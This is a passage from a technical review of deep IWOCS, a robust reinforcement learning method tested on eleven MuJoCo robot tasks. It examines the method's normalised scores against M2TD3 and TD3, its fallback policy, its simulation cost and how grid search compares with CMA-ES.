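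To limit this problem, deep IWOCS trains another network for each model and uses its prediction error to check whether a situation resembles the training data. A critic counts towards the minimum only where this error is below a threshold. The test is indirect, because the network can predict well in a situation the critic has never encountered, or badly in a familiar one that is hard to predict.

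Leaving critics out can also make a dangerous place look safe. Suppose the policy for the slippery floor learns to avoid a ledge. Its critic then has little data about the ledge and fails the test there, which leaves only the firm-floor critic. That critic gives the ledge a high value, so the candidate policy walks along it and falls off when the floor is slippery. An accurate search would detect this failure, but it would return the slippery floor, on which IWOCS has already trained. Training there again would probably produce another policy that avoids the ledge and another critic with too little data to estimate its value.

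### Choosing among stored policies

The tabular algorithm takes the action with the highest minimum value. With continuous motor commands, the robot would have to solve an optimisation problem at every step to find this action. Deep IWOCS instead uses the critics that pass the test to choose among the stored policies.

This is fast, but it rules out compromises between the policies. In the earlier example, where the mass is between 8 and 12 kilograms, training on the two extreme masses gives one controller tuned for 8 and another for 12. Each guarantees only −16. A controller tuned for 10 guarantees −4, but neither training run produces it.

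When no critic passes the test in a state, the robot follows a fallback policy. Deep IWOCS trains this policy with domain randomisation on models from across the uncertainty set, but the training maximises the average return rather than the worst-case return.

Training on a wider range of models does not always produce a better fallback. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) trains SAC and two other algorithms without randomisation and with four increasingly wide randomisation ranges. Randomisation substantially improved SAC on two walking-robot tasks. But in tests centred on the nominal model, a narrow range often helped and a wider one could undo some of the gain. A fallback policy for the worst case may still need the wide range, because the worst model can be far from the nominal one.

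### Eleven simulated robot tasks

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson tested deep IWOCS on 11 tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each task has two or three uncertain parameters, such as the mass of a body part or the friction of the floor. They trained with ten random seeds per task, for 4 or 5 million simulation steps. To search for the worst-case model, they tried both a grid search and CMA-ES, which concentrates its tests where earlier returns were low.

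The same parameter sets appear in a benchmark by Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*. Four of them show how wide the ranges are:

| Task | Uncertain parameters | Ranges | Nominal values |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 2 | Floor friction, torso mass | 0.1 to 4.0, 0.1 to 7.0 | 0.4, 6.36 |
| Hopper 2 | Floor friction, torso mass | 0.1 to 3.0, 0.1 to 3.0 | 1.00, 3.53 |
| Ant 2 | Torso mass, front left leg mass | 0.1 to 3.0, 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.33, 0.04 |
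| Ant 3 | As Ant 2, plus front right leg mass | As Ant 2, plus 0.01 to 3.0 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |

On a scale where M2TD3 scores 1.0, IWOCS averaged 2.04 with grid search and 1.88 with CMA-ES. It gained most on Hopper, the one-legged robot, and did badly on both versions of Ant, the four-legged one.

Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson suspect that the wide parameter ranges caused the Ant failures. A robot that weighs almost nothing moves chaotically, which can make the training data misleading. SAC may then fail to find a good policy for even a single fixed model within its step budget. This explanation is plausible, since the front left leg of Ant 2 can weigh anything from 0.25 to 75 times its nominal mass.

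If this explanation is right, the failure occurs in the ordinary training step, which the decoupling was supposed to make easy. It can also affect later rounds. A badly trained policy earns less reward than the best one would, so its critic's values are too low. The minimum keeps those values wherever the critic passes the test, and later training on other models cannot raise them.

### What a score of 2 means

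Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues define this kind of normalised score as

$$\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|},$$

where $v$ is a method's worst-case return. TD3 is the ordinary algorithm on which M2TD3 is based, and for this comparison it trains only on the nominal model. TD3 thus scores 0, and M2TD3 scores 1 if it does better than TD3. A score of 2 means that a method improves on TD3 by twice as much as M2TD3 does, which is different from earning twice the return.

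The score is sensitive to the gap between the two reference methods. If TD3 earns 1,000 and M2TD3 earns 1,500, a method that earns 2,000 scores 2. If M2TD3 earns only 1,100, the same method scores 10. A few tasks on which M2TD3 barely improved on TD3 can therefore make the average score high. For example, IWOCS would average 2.04 if it matched M2TD3 on ten tasks and scored 12.4 on the eleventh. Its actual results varied more than that, but the average alone cannot show how it does on a typical task.

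On some tasks, the gap between the reference methods is uncertain. In the RRLS experiments on HumanoidStandup, where a humanoid robot has to get up from the floor, M2TD3 scored 1.0 ± 3.32 and TD3 scored 0.0 ± 2.27 over ten seeds. If the ± figures are standard deviations, the gap of 1.0 has a standard error of about 1.3, so M2TD3 may not be better than TD3 on this task. On HalfCheetah, the same calculation gives a standard error of only 0.05, so the scale is much more reliable there.

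Hopper's nominal torso mass is 3.53, but the uncertainty set stops at 3.0, so TD3 trains on a heavier robot than any it is tested on. This may lower the zero point of the scale for Hopper, the robot on which IWOCS gained most.

### How much the search contributed

The appendix of the IWOCS paper lists worst-case values from before and after the search. On Hopper 2, the value was 3.35 both times in all ten seeds, so the search did not improve it, and any advantage over M2TD3 on that task must have come from something else. It is surprising that ten separately trained networks agree to three digits. They may all have reached the maximum reward possible under the worst model, or learned the same simple behaviour.

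On HalfCheetah 2, the value rose from 1.57 to about 3.0. This is much better evidence for the loop, but the gain could also come from the extra training run after each search, which lets the later policy draw on more stored policies and critics than the first one could. Training on the same number of randomly chosen models would show how much of the gain depends on finding bad ones.

The tables also appear to give two different values for the same policy under the same model. This could happen if the values came from separate batches of rollouts, since the lowest of many noisy estimates is usually below the true value. Whatever the cause, small differences between these values mean little.

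The fallback policy may account for some of the score too. In the RRLS experiments, which used the three-parameter versions of five robots, domain randomisation did well on its own:

| Method | Worst-case score | Average score over the set |
|---|---|---|
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.52 | 1.68 |
| RARL | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| TD3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NR-MDP | −0.58 | −0.58 |

NR-MDP trains the policy and adversary jointly, as RARL does, but its adversary mixes its own action into the policy's. Domain randomisation has no adversary, yet it had a higher average worst-case score than either method. On HalfCheetah it scored 1.07, slightly above M2TD3, though the difference was not statistically significant. Tanabe and colleagues, who developed M2TD3, also found that domain randomisation sometimes gave the better worst-case result.

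Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues suggest that HalfCheetah is so well balanced that changes in mass or friction hardly destabilise it, which makes cautious training unnecessary. But IWOCS's worst-case value nearly doubled on HalfCheetah 2, which does not fit easily with this explanation. Perhaps the first policy was poor for reasons unrelated to balance, such as training on an unhelpful model.

To isolate the loop's contribution, a designer could test the fallback policy alone and record how often the robot uses it. If the fallback alone came close to 2.04, the series of worst-case searches would hardly matter.

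### SAC against TD3

M2TD3 extends TD3, and the other methods in the comparison don't use SAC either. The experiment therefore compares SAC with a decoupled loop against other algorithms with joint training or domain randomisation. If SAC alone produces more robust policies than TD3, part of the gain comes from SAC.

Earlier research gives some reason to expect this. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues point out that it found SAC robust because of its randomness bonus. A policy that sometimes takes unplanned actions during training has to learn to recover from them, and some of these recoveries may also help when the robot's mass or friction changes. The Hopper 2 result fits this explanation, since the worst-case value had already reached its final level before the search, but a lucky choice of first model could also explain it.

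The decoupled design makes the missing comparison fairly easy to run, because the training step accepts any ordinary algorithm. TD3 could replace SAC without changing the search, and the separate critic would no longer be needed because TD3 has no randomness bonus to remove. EWoK, which resamples the simulator's next states, was tested with both SAC and TD3 as base algorithms, so its results depend less on either one.

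M2TD3 also measures harm differently from IWOCS. To reuse its stored data, M2TD3 searches for parameters that lower the critic's average prediction over states from many different models. Tanabe and colleagues acknowledge that this average differs from the policy's performance under the selected parameters, even when the critic is perfect. IWOCS runs the candidate policy under each model and measures its returns, so its search target is closer to what the final score measures. This could be an advantage of a separate search, but a joint method could also run such tests occasionally.

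### Grid search and CMA-ES

Grid search scored 0.16 higher than CMA-ES on average. If the results vary between seeds as much as M2TD3's do in the RRLS experiments, the standard error of a difference is about 0.2, so the 0.16 could easily be due to chance. The gap of about 1 between IWOCS and M2TD3 would be five standard errors, which is too large for seed noise alone to explain, but it could still come from SAC or from the scale.

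Grid search has an advantage when there are only two or three parameters. With two parameters and ten values for each, a grid has 100 models. The CMA-ES search tests 600, in six generations of 100, and may still settle around the wrong minimum.

The final scores may also favour grid search because the standard RRLS test runs a finished policy on an evenly spaced grid of models and takes the lowest average return. A grid search that uses the same points during training can miss the model that determines this score only because of noise. CMA-ES may find a worse model between the points, but protecting the policy against that model would not necessarily improve the test score.

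Kim and Sreenath raise a more general version of this concern, arguing that methods which test a finite number of candidate models can miss a worst case that lies between them. The objection applies to both training and testing, so a policy could earn 2.04 on the grid and still fail at a mass that neither the search nor the final test tried.

### Simulation outside the training budget

Each round of deep IWOCS with CMA-ES includes a large number of tests. The search runs for six generations of 100 models, and IWOCS repeats it for each of ten settings of the prediction-error threshold. It has to repeat the search because changing the threshold changes which critics count, and therefore the policy. The total is

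$$6\times100\times10=6{,}000$$

tests per round.

Episodes in these tasks last up to 1,000 steps. If each test is one full episode, a single round's search takes 6 million simulation steps, more than the whole training budget of 4 or 5 million, so the budget cannot include the search. Hopper, Walker and Ant episodes can end early if the robot falls, which reduces the total, but HalfCheetah episodes always last the full 1,000 steps.

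M2TD3 does not need these extra tests because it finds bad parameters by following its critic's gradient. IWOCS therefore uses far more simulation when the two methods have equal training budgets. After three rounds, its searches alone could have used 18 million steps, enough for three more M2TD3 training runs of 5 million steps each.

M2TD3 could benefit from those runs. In the RRLS experiments on Hopper, its score had a standard deviation of 0.65 across seeds. Training four policies and keeping the best would raise the average score from 1.0 to about 1.7, if the results are roughly normally distributed and the tests identify the best policy. Training a single policy for longer might help less, because Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues chose 5 million steps to compare the methods after they had converged. RARL may be an exception, because on Walker it stabilised only near the end of the 5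 million steps.

Counting steps exaggerates the burden of testing, because a test step only runs the policy, while a training step also updates several networks. The 100 models in each generation can also run in parallel, as can the ten thresholds, so a designer with 1,000 processors would wait only as long as six consecutive episodes take.

If IWOCS chooses its final policy by taking whichever of the ten thresholds has the highest estimated worst-case return, that estimate will be too high on average (the optimiser's curse) unless it is recomputed from new rollouts.

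### Results without a guarantee

All 11 tasks have coupled uncertainty sets, so neither the theory behind the decoupling nor IWOCS's stopping test guarantees a robust policy. The measured scores are therefore the only evidence that deep IWOCS works on these robots.

The tests keep the parameters fixed during each episode, which is reasonable for masses. Tanabe and colleagues give the example of mass-produced robot arms that differ slightly because of manufacturing errors. Each arm keeps its own parameters, but one controller has to work on all of them. Fixed parameters are also reasonable for ageing if the arm changes too slowly to matter within an episode.

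A high score in these tests is weak evidence that a policy can handle parameters that change during an episode, because switching models can give the adversary more options when the set is coupled, as Grand-Clément showed. For example, a Hopper that copes with every constant friction value might still fall on a floor with patches of ice, where friction changes from one step to the next.

### Later tests

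No independent re-test of IWOCS appears to have been published by October 2026. No experiment seems to have compared decoupled with joint training using the same base algorithm and the same total amount of simulation for both.

RRLS would suit such a comparison because it already has the parameter sets and a standard test procedure, but its published experiments did not include IWOCS. Even if they had, the check would not have been independent, because Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson also co-wrote RRLS. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024) lists one other benchmark suite dedicated to robust reinforcement learning, Robust-Gymnasium, which can disturb observations, actions and rewards as well as the robot's dynamics. The survey describes both suites as young and not yet widely adopted.

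Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, criticise a different kind of separation. Most methods that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour first fit a model to the record and then train a policy on it, so the policy has no influence on the model. Chen and colleagues adapt the model to the policy instead. Their objection does not apply directly to IWOCS, which selects each new model in response to the current candidate policy. It would apply to a method that picked one supposedly worst model at the start and never searched again.
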